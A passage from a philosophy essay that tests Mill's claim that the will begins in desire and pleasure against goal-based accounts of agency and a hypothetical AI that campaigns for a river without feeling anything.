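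Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, suggest starting with goals instead of reward. They define a goal as a ranking of patterns of experience. "Experience" here means sequences of actions and observations, which need not feel like anything. If you only want to walk to the park, every route there is equivalent. If you also want a coffee on the way, you have to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. The goal determines which differences matter, and no separate reward has to be added.

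These results pose a difficulty for simple versions of hedonism, and for any other view that assumes a single scale must lie behind everything an agent does. But they don't show whether an agent can have a terminal goal other than reward. Even if one number could express everything the campaigner wants, she would still want a clean river, not the number. Abel and Ho similarly treat reward as a notation whose meaning comes from the preferences it stands for.

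### An agent that feels nothing

Suppose engineers built an AI system to campaign for the river. It drafts petitions, finds another way to take samples after a flood, and stops taking them when the court no longer needs them. It keeps this up for twenty years and feels nothing. Someone might use it to argue against Mill's account of the will:

1. The system pursues a goal.
2. It has never felt pleasure or pain.
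3. So an agent can pursue a goal without pleasure having formed or maintained it.
4. So a person can too.

The last step doesn't follow. Mill was making a claim about what observation shows in human beings, so a machine built on other principles isn't a counterexample, just as a submarine travelling underwater without gills doesn't show whether a fish could. The third step does refute the view that goals by their nature require pleasure.

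Mill could also reply that the system has neither desire nor will. He defined desire as a feeling, so a system that finds nothing pleasant or painful desires nothing. He thought the will begins in desire, so a system that has never desired anything has no will. On this view, the system has a goal only in a thinner sense, such as Abel and Ho's. They hold that goals combine with knowledge to control behaviour, and they distinguish goals from desires, which may not affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational.

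The reply is fair about desire but less convincing about will. Mill described the will as the active side of the mind and presented its origin in desire as a discovery. If nothing can count as will unless it began in desire, then "Will is the child of desire" is true by definition, and no observation of a person or a machine could count against it. Mill would do better to say that the system might have something like a will, but that in people the will begins with pleasure. He would then have to explain what pleasure contributes in people, if a machine can plan, adapt and persist without it.

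The second step of the argument is also uncertain when applied to real systems. Calling a signal a reward doesn't make it a pleasure, and nothing about the litter robot's score suggests that the robot enjoys tidying up. But this doesn't show that no artificial agent feels anything. Philosophers disagree about what pleasure is. If it is whatever makes some options seem better than others, as Carruthers's theory might suggest, a large network could conceivably have it. If it requires a living body, no current system has it. Asking a language model won't settle this, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing about feelings and could produce a convincing answer either way.

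If some current systems do feel pleasure, they are no better as counterexamples than people are. Researchers would have to remove the pleasure, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the system kept pursuing its goal. That might be easier in an artificial network than in a brain, since researchers can alter the network's internal activity directly, but they would first have to know which activity was the pleasure.
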